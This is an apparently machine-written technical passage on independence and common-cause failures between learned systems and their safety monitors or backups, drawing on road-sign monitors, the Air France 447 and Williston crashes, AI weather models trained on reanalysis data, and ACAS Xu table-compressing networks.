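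Some developers train a monitor to predict how accurate another network will be. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) added haze and blur to pictures of road signs and measured how accurately an existing network read each degraded set. They labelled the sets by that accuracy. Above 70% meant normal driving, 40% to 70% meant a lower top speed, and below 40% meant that the car should stop or hand over to a person. They then trained a second network, the monitor, to predict the label from a picture. In service, it would receive the same pictures as the sign reader. It should recognise fog, but its training gives it no basis for flagging a clear picture of a sign that the sign reader has always misread. Its labels also describe the accuracy of only one version of the sign reader, and Vardal and colleagues' retraining process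 includes rebuilding the monitor.

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, measured what happens without that rebuilding. They used 434 recorded runs of robot arms under four learned controllers, and trained monitors to predict from a controller's internal values whether a run would fail. They scored each monitor by how often it rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average score fell from an already weak 0.62 on the original task to 0.536 after a switch to another task. Each switch also replaced the controller with a version trained for the new task, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the new task.

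In simulations with changes such as dimmer light or a moved camera, a detector of unfamiliar inputs did better than the fixed failure monitor on three of five sets of tests and worse on the other two. The detector's scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.81, so a good result in one setting was a poor guide to its performance in another.

Jadhav and colleagues recovered some of the loss by adjusting the monitor's last layer after every run, based on whether the run had succeeded. This raised the score on the real robots to 0.656. The method suits a robot that often drops things, but a monitor on a boiler with one demand a year would have almost no data to learn from. The monitor also changes during service, as the controller does, so earlier tests of the pair go out of date even sooner.

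A monitor can also miss failures because it came from the same development process as the controller. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI coding agents write programs for five tasks, including video games and managing a computer service, along with checks to detect when a program's assumptions no longer held. When the researchers changed the environment, the checks written by one agent, Codex, missed 52% to 89% of the resulting failures in four tasks and caught all eight in the fifth.

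An outside monitor that had learned the normal ranges of each program's records missed at most 18% of failures in three of those four tasks, and 61% in the other. In those three tasks, it also raised false alarms in 52% to 69% of the changed situations that the program could still handle. Shared misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason that the agents' own checks did worse. When the researchers told Codex that it would learn of a problem only through the checks, the share of failures missed in new programs fell from 69% to 6% in one game and from 95% to zero in an office task. Three other models given the same explanation still missed at least 84%.

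### Training the controller with the monitor's help

Developers commonly retrain a model on data from service. According to the 2024 version of the Ferreira survey, this should improve long-term safety when the data are those a monitor has flagged as unsafe. It probably does, but it also removes the failures that the monitor catches, as in version A of the boiler's network. If retraining removes all of these and introduces no new failures, the monitor misses every remaining failure and its coverage is zero. Terrosi and colleagues list this possibility as a question for future research.

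A network trained with the monitor active may also come to rely on it, as Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment suggested. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers in simulation to look for this and found that it sometimes happens (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*). In a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, controllers trained with a safety layer docked successfully in 92% of tests with the layer active and 34% without it.

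Penalising the controller for each intervention reduced the dependence but did not reliably remove it. In the same task, penalised controllers succeeded 73% of the time with the safety layer and 46% without it. In a three-dimensional version, penalised controllers did equally well either way, and controllers that balanced a pendulum showed no dependence whether or not they were penalised. Within the affected groups, whether a controller became dependent varied with the random seed.

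*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that a learned controller's dependence on its safety layer is not a problem if the layer stays active in service. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained behind such a layer can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. Neither argument covers hazards that the layer misses. Suppose a driver that depends on its monitor creates a dangerous situation every 10 hours instead of every 1,000, and the monitor's coverage rises from 99% to 99.9% because most of these situations are easy. The car then has an accident every 10,000 hours instead of every 100,000, even though the monitor's coverage has improved.

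### Retesting the pair

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned component, which they acknowledge is much more work than testing the two separately. In the earlier car example, to support a claim of 99% coverage, the monitor must catch about 300 dangerous failures of the new network without missing any. At one failure every 1,000 hours, collecting them takes 300,000 hours of driving. Testing the claimed accident rate directly takes about as long, so the tempting calculation saves time only by omitting this step.

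Simulation can produce failures faster, and replaying recorded failures with the monitor avoids waiting for new ones. Staged failures are less reliable. Guan and colleagues first tested their vision-language model on a fixed set of staged failures. It accepted none of them from one camera angle, because every staged hover was above the rim. In later training runs with that camera, hovers made up 81% of the failures it accepted. They recommend testing a monitor on failures that the current controller produces, as well as on staged cases near the boundary between success and failure.

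Those failures become harder to collect as the controller improves. In the main experiment, 10,000 attempts by the untrained robot produced 1,592 hovers on which to test the vision-language model, while 10,000 attempts by the trained robot produced 175.

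## Shared sensors and shared assumptions

Retraining can leave a monitor without coverage, but a monitor may also never have had the coverage its designers expected, because it depends on something the controller also depends on. A shared sensor is the obvious case, but in a car or an aircraft the shared part is often harder to spot. The channels may run on separate computers and be built by separate teams, but still use the same map, clock or assumption about the road.

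### From the road to the brakes

An engineer can look for shared parts by tracing both channels from the outside world to the actuator, the device that carries out the command, and listing what each channel uses. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) count sensors, perception, positioning, maps, prediction and planning as parts of a driving channel. They leave out the actuators for steering and acceleration because all the channels share them.

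Suppose a learned system drives a car and a conventional one brakes in emergencies. The table lists things that both might use, with an invented fault for each:

| Shared part | Fault | Effect on both channels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Low sun dazzles the only forward camera | Both miss a pedestrian |
| Calibration | A knock turns the sensor mount by 1 degree | Both place a pedestrian 50 metres away about 0.9 metres to one side |
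| Clock | Measurements are 0.1 seconds older than their timestamps | At 20 m/s, both use distances that are 2 metres out of date |
| Map and positioning | The map shows a road with junctions as a motorway | Both rule out crossing traffic |
| Power | A voltage drop restarts both computers | Neither can brake until it has restarted |
| Operational design domain | The team that wrote it left out pedestrians | Nobody tests either channel with a pedestrian |
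| Actuator | A brake line leaks | Both command braking, and the car barely slows |

Such faults can cause nearly all of the joint failures even when they are rare, as in the beta-factor model of the boiler's two trips.

A shared assumption can be harder for an assessor to find than a shared power supply or brake line, because it may not appear on any engineering drawing. If the developers of both channels worked from the same operational design domain document, an omission in it affects both channels, even if the developers never met.

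### A rule check that reads the planner's object list

Developers often put a conventional check behind a learned planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path. Examples include Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and NVIDIA's Safety Force Field. Fu and colleagues explain that these algorithms compare a planned path with safety limits and traffic rules, and pass on only commands that stay within them. The check can therefore stop a dangerous plan regardless of why the planner produced it.

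In a typical arrangement, a learned detector turns the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position and speed. The planner uses the list to propose a path. The check then uses the same list to calculate whether the car could still stop for each object. If the detector has missed a pedestrian, the check doesn't test the distance to that pedestrian, and a dangerous path passes as long as the car could stop for everything on the list.

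Let m be the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian in the car's path, u the probability that the planner makes a dangerous choice although the pedestrian is on the list, and c the share of those choices that the check stops. For small probabilities:

probability of an accident ≈ m + u × (1 − c)

Suppose m and u are both 0.001. Without a check, the total is 0.002. A check that stops 99% of dangerous plans reduces it to 0.00101, and a perfect check would reduce it to 0.001. If the developers measured coverage by feeding bad plans to the check, they would report 99%, even though the check covers only about 50% of all the car's dangerous failures.

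To reduce m, the check needs its own way of detecting the pedestrian, such as the separate LiDAR detector in Perception Simplex. The first term then becomes m × q, where q is the share of missed pedestrians that the second detector also misses. In the recorded drives that Cao, Jaber and colleagues analysed, a LiDAR detector backing up the camera would have had a q of 0.28 within 10 metres and 0.76 beyond 50 metres. A q of 0.28 would remove almost three quarters of the accidents that a perfect check on the shared list could not prevent.

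### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The accident shows how one physical cause can disturb three carefully separated channels, although none of the systems involved were learned.

An aircraft calculates its airspeed from two pressures. A Pitot probe, a tube that faces forward, measures the total pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the static pressure around the aircraft. The A330 had three Pitot probes, each supplying a different computer. Three more computers controlled the probes' heaters. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigators at BEA, describes three speed systems that functioned independently.

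The investigators found no malfunction in the heater computers but concluded that ice crystals had probably obstructed the probes. At high altitude, crystals bounce off the outside of a probe but can enter the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drains clear them, they block the tube, usually for a minute or two, and the measured airspeed drops. Separate heater computers could not prevent this because all three probes were flying through the same air.

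According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the speeds on the standby and right displays fell moments later. The standby instrument used the same probe as the third computer, so it was not a fourth channel.

The disagreement between the speeds disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched the flight controls from normal law to alternate law, a mode with fewer protections. Normal law prevents the A330 from stalling even if a pilot holds the stick fully back, but alternate law does not. A single cause had therefore removed both the autopilot and the protection against a human pilot's mistakes.

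The aircraft still had a stall warning, which used a different kind of sensor to measure the angle between the wings and the airflow. But the warning also depended on the airspeed sensors, because the software treated the angle readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. This rule was meant to prevent false warnings in weak airflow. During the stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit and the warning stopped.

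BEA blames the crash on the blockage, inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall, which lasted until the aircraft hit the sea four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that Airbus and Air France already knew about the sensors' shared icing problem and had begun modifying aircraft, though not this one. The European regulator had recognised how severe such events could be but had not made the modification compulsory.

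Other information on board could have exposed a false airspeed. BEA gives the example of an A330 flying at Mach 0.8 into a 30-knot headwind. If ice makes the indicated speed fall to Mach 0.3, the computer subtracts a false airspeed from a correct ground speed and calculates a 249-knot tailwind. Real wind doesn't change that much in seconds, so the sudden shift could reveal the error even if all three probes gave the same wrong reading. A learned model that estimated airspeed from engine thrust, attitude and ground speed could offer similar protection, but only if it did not also use the Pitot readings as inputs.

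### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) hit the trailer of a truck turning left across the road near Williston, Florida. The crash killed the car's driver. Tesla's Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed, and the car also had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), finds that Autopilot did not slow the car, the warning did not sound and the emergency brakes did not operate. The recorded data suggest that the warning and emergency braking were both switched on.

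Emergency braking, on paper a second channel that could catch Autopilot's mistakes, used the same forward camera and radar as Autopilot's cruise control, according to *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report on the same crash by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The camera's software classified vehicles using a large collection of pictures of their rear ends, and the side of a trailer was not a recognised target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car, but the truck was crossing the car's path.

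The two functions therefore shared a detection limit. It is less clear what each sensor registered, because the car kept no record of detecting a vehicle or object, and the camera images that investigators recovered were from an earlier event. Either sensor could have prevented braking by itself, because the emergency system needed both to agree. NTSB describes the same condition for objects that the camera could not classify as vehicles.

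Requiring a camera and a radar to agree before a car brakes reduces false braking, which can itself cause a crash, but it makes the two sensors worse than one at detecting obstacles. If each sensor independently misses 5% of obstacles, a car that brakes only when both detect one will miss almost 10%, compared with 0.25% for a car that brakes when either does.

The car had time to stop. NHTSA calculates that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph the car travelled about 230 metres in that time, and it would have needed about 85 metres to stop with the brakes and delay from the earlier stopping example.

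A different manufacturer's emergency braking would probably not have helped. NHTSA asked a dozen car makers, and none had designed its system to brake for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. On a test track, neither a Model S nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to a crossing target, although both avoided most rear-end collisions. An earlier research project had found that a crossing vehicle is in view only briefly and would be hard to detect without increasing false braking, a difficulty that engineers at different companies shared.

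The assumptions about the road overlapped too. According to Tesla's manual, the steering function was for roads with entry and exit ramps, where no traffic should cross. The highway at Williston had a median but also ordinary junctions. Tesla's software classified it from map data as a "preferred roadway" and allowed speeds up to 90 mph. Both systems were operating on a road where crossing traffic was normal, and neither could reliably detect it. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

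The remaining channel was the driver. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB calls steering-wheel torque a poor measure of attention, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. The agency found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also faulted a design that let him stop paying attention for so long.

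### When nothing is broken

NHTSA found no defect in the Tesla, because the systems had performed as designed. Engineers use the term functional insufficiency when every part works but the design cannot handle the situation. A fault, by contrast, is something like a flipped memory bit or a program that has locked up. The car industry covers faults in ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies in ISO 21448.

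An insufficiency may be in performance, such as a camera network that detects pedestrians poorly in rain, or in the specification, such as a requirement that omits crossing traffic. It does no harm until a triggering condition occurs. The system then produces a wrong internal output, such as a missed object or a wrong prediction. Fu and colleagues describe a road test in which a car turning right detected a pedestrian correctly but failed to predict that he would cross the street. The car did not slow down, and the human driver took over.

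Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements that companies had reported to California for 2021. A disengagement is an occasion on which an automated car stops driving itself, and most are not accidents. Insufficiencies caused disengagements five times as often as faults did. This ratio is approximate because the companies' descriptions are often vague and differ in detail. It may also reflect how well engineers already handle faults, using methods such as error-correcting memory.

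An exact copy of a driving channel has every insufficiency of the original. If dangerous failures followed the same five-to-one ratio, a copy could prevent at most the one sixth that come from faults.

Redundant channels offer more protection when they differ from one another. Fu and colleagues tested three driving systems (Baidu Apollo, Autoware.Auto and comma.ai's openpilot) in one simulated traffic situation and concluded that switching to another, possibly less advanced, system at the right moment could avoid some insufficiencies. The result is modest because it comes from a single situation, and the systems' decisions did not affect what happened next in the simulation. The car would also need a way to determine when to switch.

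How the two channels differ also matters. The team sorted the insufficiencies in over ten hours of road-test videos into four groups: the car's model of its surroundings, its planned movements, its handling of traffic rules, and its operational design domain. A second set of sensors mainly addresses the first group. It will not help if both channels use the same wrong speed limit, or if neither can tell that the car has left the roads it was designed for.

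### How vehicle makers separate their channels

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, has gone furthest in separating the sensors. It built one test fleet that drives on cameras alone and another that uses only radar and LiDAR. Its planned product combines the two subsystems, each with a complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) contrasts this with sensor fusion, in which all the sensors contribute to one model and therefore form one channel.

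Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, which republishes a Mobileye article, explains that a camera gives distance only indirectly, through cues such as perspective, shading and motion. LiDAR measures distance directly, so it won't necessarily repeat the camera's error. But both sensors are exposed to the same conditions, and heavy spray can affect both.

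The design is also supposed to require much less testing. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a fused system needs hundreds of millions of hours of data after each software update, whereas separate subsystems need only tens of thousands. The argument relies on multiplying failure rates. If each subsystem makes a dangerous perception error once in 10,000 hours, and the errors are independent, the chance that both make one in the same hour is one in a hundred million.

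Mobileye would have to show that the two subsystems are independent, and Gottschalk and colleagues found that this takes roughly as much data as testing the pair together. Here that would be about 300 million hours of driving, which the design was intended to avoid. The design therefore reduces testing only if there is another reason to believe that the subsystems are independent.

Two working fleets are good evidence that each subsystem can drive alone, but Mobileye's documents do not report how often the two subsystems make errors at the same time. In a later announcement, Mobileye says only that it believes the combination will go longer between failures. Mobileye also uses RSS to check both subsystems' plans. Each check uses its own model of the surroundings, so the two do not depend on a shared object list. But if both checks assume the same braking strength and rain halves the actual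 strength, both will approve plans that leave too little room to stop.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in American cities, combines cameras, radar and LiDAR so that one sensor can make up for another's weaknesses. Fu and colleagues describe fusion as a classic remedy for insufficiencies, since the software can rely more on the camera in clear weather and on the radar in rain. Fusion may also detect a pedestrian from a faint shape in the camera image and a weak radar echo, when neither channel would report the pedestrian separately. A fused system that misses one pedestrian in a million misses as many as two separate channels that each miss one in 10,000 and share 1% of their misses. But a mistake in the fusion software affects everything the car detects.

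Tesla has moved the other way and now relies on cameras alone. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argues that radar and LiDAR make a car less safe when they contradict the cameras, because the software must then decide which sensor to rely on. He has a point about false alarms, since each added sensor brings its own if the car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle. If the car brakes only when the sensors agree, as the Williston car did, each added sensor brings its own misses. The radar in that car could prevent braking when the camera detected an obstacle, but could not trigger braking when the camera missed one.

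However, removing a sensor leaves the cause of the disagreement in place. If dust hides a pedestrian from the camera, a camera-only car has no other type of sensor that might detect them. Several cameras help when a parked van blocks the view of one, and five cameras halved the rate of shared errors in Nagao and Machida's simulated car. They help less in darkness or fog, which affect all the cameras at once. Musk regards disagreement between sensors as a source of error, but it is also the only sign that one of them may be wrong. A car can respond to it cautiously, for instance by planning a path only through space that both channels report as free, an approach that Fu and colleagues found in earlier work. The car then stops or slows more often than necessary.

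NVIDIA, which supplies computers and driving software to car makers, claims that its computing hardware, sensors and software are diverse. Its safety report also describes a move to end-to-end driving, in which one large learned model turns sensor data directly into a path. The company recommends adding guardrails to such models, and its design runs a conventional driving stack beside the learned one.

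An end-to-end model may not produce an object list, in which case the conventional stack has to get one elsewhere. If the conventional stack has its own detector and sensors, it can catch a pedestrian that the learned model missed. If developers instead train the end-to-end model to output an object list and feed that list to the conventional stack, the two are no more independent than a learned planner and a rule check that share a detector. Either design could be described as a learned stack with a classical backup.

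## Learned models trained on the output of the conventional system

Developers often train a learned model on a conventional model's output, so a learned system can make the same mistakes as its conventional backup even when the two have separate sensors, computers and maps. Suppose a boiler's owner wants a neural network that estimates the pressure from fuel flow and temperature. An older set of equations already calculates the pressure from other readings, so the owner uses several years of its results as the right answers for training. If the equations give a figure 1 bar too low whenever the burner runs hard, the network learns the same error.

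A network can pick up the equations' errors from its training targets, as here, or from its live inputs, if those include values the equations calculated. The scoring data can then hide them. If the equations read 1 bar low and the owner tests the network against them, a network that also reads 1 bar low gets a perfect score. All three problems occur in weather forecasting, where researchers have compared learned and physics-based models on the same days and places.

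### Where a learned weather model gets its data

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into grid boxes and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. One of the best known is the IFS, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The IFS needs a starting value for every box, but most boxes contain no instruments, so ECMWF takes a short forecast from the previous run and adjusts it to fit new observations. Forecasters call the result an analysis. Where observations are sparse, the analysis stays close to the physics model's forecast, including its errors.

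A reanalysis repeats this process for past decades with one version of the model. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, is the usual training material for learned weather models, which typically work as follows:

1. Developers train a network on ERA5, often on the years 1979 to 2017. It receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and has to predict the state some hours later.
2. They may then fine-tune it on the analyses that a weather centre made at the time, as Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, explain. In service it will receive data of this type.
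3. In service, the network starts from the latest analysis. Each state it predicts becomes the input for the next step.
4. Developers compare the forecast with a later analysis.

Two Google DeepMind models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, start from ECMWF's analyses (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*). NOAA, the American weather agency, made its learned model AIGFS by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, call AIGFS an emulator of GFS, NOAA's physics-based model. The word "independent" can mislead. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) applies it to systems that need no physics-based methods to run, and notes that their training data may still come from physics-based models.

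A learned model can nevertheless outperform the physics-based model behind its training data. Observations have corrected each analysis, so a network can learn to avoid many of the errors that the IFS makes between Monday's analysis and Thursday's, but not an error that is in both analyses. Wessel and colleagues may have found such an error. Physics-based models have difficulty with the stable layer of air that forms near the ground at night, and ECMWF's forecasts underestimated the frequency of hot extremes more at night than by day. The learned models showed a weaker form of the same pattern, possibly inherited from their training data.

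Live inputs add errors that change from day to day. If today's analysis puts a Pacific storm 100 km too far east, the learned and conventional forecasts both start with the storm in the wrong place. If the analysis doesn't arrive, neither can start. Wessel and colleagues mention the first learned models that forecast directly from observations, which would remove this dependence on the analysis during operation.

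### How a shared error hides

Suppose two forecasts of tomorrow's temperature share an error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Variances of independent errors add, so each forecast has a total error variance of 2² + 1² = 5. The shared error contributes 4 of that 5, so the correlation between the two forecasts' total errors is 4/5, or 0.8.

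Averaging the forecasts halves the variance of their separate errors, from 1 to 0.5, but the variance of the shared error stays at 4, so the average has a variance of 4.5. Adding more forecasts with the same shared error could never reduce the average's variance below 4.

Subtracting one forecast from the other cancels the shared error completely. The gap between them has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, or a standard deviation of 1.4 degrees, while the error of their average has a standard deviation of 2.1. The table compares this pair with two equally accurate forecasts whose errors are independent. The last column shows what a developer would measure by scoring the first pair against an analysis that contains the same shared error:

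| | Shared error, true values | Independent errors, true values | Shared error, measured against the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of one forecast | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Correlation of the errors | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical gap between forecasts | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Error of the average | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The developer would conclude that the two forecasts fail independently and that their average is three times as accurate as it really is. Real errors cancel less completely, because new observations correct some of the starting analysis's errors before the later analysis is made. The score therefore mainly misses errors that persist, such as a valley that is always too warm in the model.

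### Ordinary days and record heat

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles from the two Google DeepMind models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points, for land temperatures in 2022. They scored forecasts made three days ahead against ECMWF's analyses, using a standard score for probability forecasts. WeatherNext2 improved on the physics-based ensemble by 25% and WeatherGen by 17%. A simple statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble, fitted to its 2018 and 2019 forecasts, improved it by 14%. Much of the learned models' advantage on ordinary days may therefore come from removing systematic errors, which doesn't require a new way of forecasting.

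The learned ensembles also did better on record heat (temperatures above the 1979–2017 maximum for the place, month and hour). Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ensembles. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every physics-based forecast made 12 or 36 hours earlier, while the learned models assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

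These results depend on which dataset is treated as the true temperature. ECMWF's analyses contain 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. The two differ most over mountains, partly because ERA5's grid boxes are about 31 km wide and those of ECMWF's operational model are about 9 km wide (Wessel and colleagues swap these two widths).

The next table shows how the choice affects forecasts of record heat made three days ahead. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record fell and 0 if not:

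| Data treated as the truth | WeatherNext2 against the physics-based ensemble | WeatherGen against the physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's analyses | 24% better | 21% better |
| 5,778 weather stations | 10% better | 7% better |
| ERA5 | worse | worse |

An earlier version of WeatherGen, trained only on ERA5 and tested on data from 2020, showed the opposite pattern. It beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 and came last when scored against ECMWF's analyses. Wessel and colleagues conclude that learned models inherit the biases of their training data.

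Weather station readings are the best evidence that the learned models' advantage is real, since nobody trained the models directly on them. The test is not fully independent, however, because both analyses use these readings. The gains were larger, at 19% and 16%, in forecasts made three and a half days ahead, which fall in daytime for most land areas.

However, complete misses were also much more common at the stations. About half of station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, and 62% to 63% were hotter than every physics-based forecast. Part of the increase is probably due to local peaks that a grid box averages out. A weather service that warned of a record whenever either a learned or a physics-based ensemble included one would miss only the records that both missed. If the two ensembles missed 50% and 62% of records, the service would miss between 12% and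 50%, depending on how much the misses overlapped, or 31% if they were independent.

### Why other studies favoured the physics-based model

Some earlier comparisons found that learned models were worse at forecasting records, but most of these comparisons used models that give a single value instead of an ensemble. Training such a model to minimise its average squared error teaches it to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 41 degrees and a 70% chance of 35, the best forecast by that measure is 36.8 degrees, which gives no warning of a 40-degree record. A single run of a physics-based model forecasts one possible outcome, so it sometimes reaches 41.

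Biegert and colleagues compared three single-value learned models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They used 2022 forecasts for land areas outside the Antarctic, made one to ten days ahead:

| Model | Heat records missed | Forecast heat records that did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast (learned) | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora (learned) | 73% | 29% |
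| Pangu-Weather (learned) | 82% | 50% |

HRES looks best if a study counts only the occasions when a record was broken, because this ignores its false alarms. Aurora generally looks best on a score that counts both misses and false alarms but can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Neither score suits heat warnings, where a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm but false alarms still matter.

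Biegert and colleagues separated each model's usable information from its tendency to forecast too many or too few records. They found that all four models had roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather had somewhat less. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), a related study that included another learned model, FuXi, reported more favourable results for learned models, with GraphCast and FuXi giving the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. Similar amounts of information are what one would expect from models that start from the same analysis, but they do not prove that the models make the same errors.

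### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasts can be tested with less reliance on a model's analysis, because forecasters determine each storm's actual position and strength from satellites, aircraft and other observations. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that, in preliminary results for 2025, Google DeepMind's hurricane model had the most accurate track and intensity forecasts in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Its five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for NOAA's GFS, according to preliminary figures in Ars Technica's *Google's new hurricane model was breathtakingly good this season*. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, in 2026 up to 6 September, the DeepMind model was again ahead of all other public track guidance and of the National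 Hurricane Center's official forecast.

ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, beat its physics-based counterpart on hurricane tracks in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes it as having basically no skill at forecasting intensity. ClickOrlando's *the future of forecasting ai emerges as top hurricane model in 2025* (2026) notes that official intensity errors were well above normal that season, largely because many storms strengthened rapidly.

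The difference between the two learned models probably comes from their training targets. A hurricane's strongest winds occupy a narrow ring around the eye, and a grid with boxes 31 km wide smooths them out. A network trained only on such data would learn to predict hurricanes that are too weak. Google DeepMind also trained its hurricane model on 45 years of tropical cyclone records, which the grid has not smoothed. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that the extra records made the difference.

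### Do combined forecasts beat either alone?

NOAA's HGEFS combines a learned ensemble with a physics-based one. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports NOAA's claim that the combined ensemble consistently outperformed both of its parts in initial testing. The learned ensemble on its own extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours compared with the physics-based one.

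A gain like this shows that the errors differ, but not that they are independent. When two equally accurate forecasts have an error correlation of r, averaging them multiplies the error variance by (1 + r)/2. Any correlation below 1 therefore reduces the variance, and the correlation of 0.8 in the temperature example reduces it by 10%.

When forecasts differ in accuracy, a plain average can be worse than the best forecast alone. If the hurricane errors of 165 and 360 miles were independent, the average of the two forecasts would typically be wrong by about 198 miles, compared with 165 for the better one. Giving each forecast the best possible weight would reduce the error to about 150 miles. *TaiJi* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026) trains a small network to choose such weights for each place and forecast length, based on the recent state of the atmosphere. It combines three learned models with two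 ECMWF physics-based forecasts. On 2020 data, the combination beat the strongest baseline in nearly every comparison, including forecasts up to ten days ahead.

Another method, spectral nudging, pulls the large-scale winds of a physics-based model towards a learned forecast and leaves the smaller scales to the physics. *Machine Learning (ML)-Physics Fusion Model Outperforms Both Physics-Only and ML-Only Models* (2025) nudged the Shanghai Typhoon Model towards FuXi and got lower average track errors than either model alone. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) nudges ECMWF's physics-based ensemble towards the learned AIFS ensemble. The nudged forecast may be better, but it is a poor check on the learned model. If AIFS wrongly predicts which coast a storm will hit, nudging pulls the physics-based forecast towards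 the same error. A weather service that wants an independent check would have to keep running the physics-based model without nudging.

Forecasters could measure how much the errors of a learned model and a physics-based model overlap by counting how often both fail on the same event. *WP-MIP* (2026) describes a project, supported by the World Meteorological Organization, to collect physics-based, learned and hybrid forecasts in one database, which would make such counts easier.

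### Neural networks that copy a collision-avoidance table

Learned weather models train on data that observations have partly corrected, but other learned models train only on the conventional system's output. Engineers call a learned model a surrogate model when it stands in for a slower or larger conventional one. A well-studied example comes from ACAS Xu, which tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft.

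The designers of ACAS Xu modelled how two aircraft might move, calculated the expected penalty for each possible instruction in each situation, and stored the results in tables. In flight, the system looks up the penalties using the distance between the two aircraft, their directions and speeds, the time until they reach the same height, and its own previous instruction. It then chooses the option with the lowest penalty. The five options are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

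Each of the five tables corresponds to one previous instruction and covers nearly 90 million situations. Together they need several gigabytes, but a current flight management computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). In *Policy Compression*, Julian and colleagues (2016) therefore proposed training a neural network to reproduce the tables in much less space. A widely used later version has 45 small networks.

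Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of those networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables 92% to 99% of the time when the table gave "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time when it called for a turn. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since a strong left turn in place of a weak one counts as an error. But "clear of conflict" fills most of the table, so a network can have high average accuracy while doing badly on the conflicts the system is meant to resolve.

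### A network with part of the table as backup

A team that included Airbus engineers proposed a remedy in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Their design uses the network only where they can prove that it matches the table:

1. The engineers divide the possible situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points in the table.
2. For each box, they calculate every instruction that the network could give anywhere inside it. The network passes if the table gives each of those instructions in at least one corner. In 87% of the boxes the table gives only one instruction, so the network has to match it exactly.
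3. A fast verification program deals with the easy boxes. It can prove a match but not a mismatch, so slower programs examine the rest, which took two to three days.
4. The engineers store the boxes that fail, with the relevant extract of the table. They call this store the safety net.
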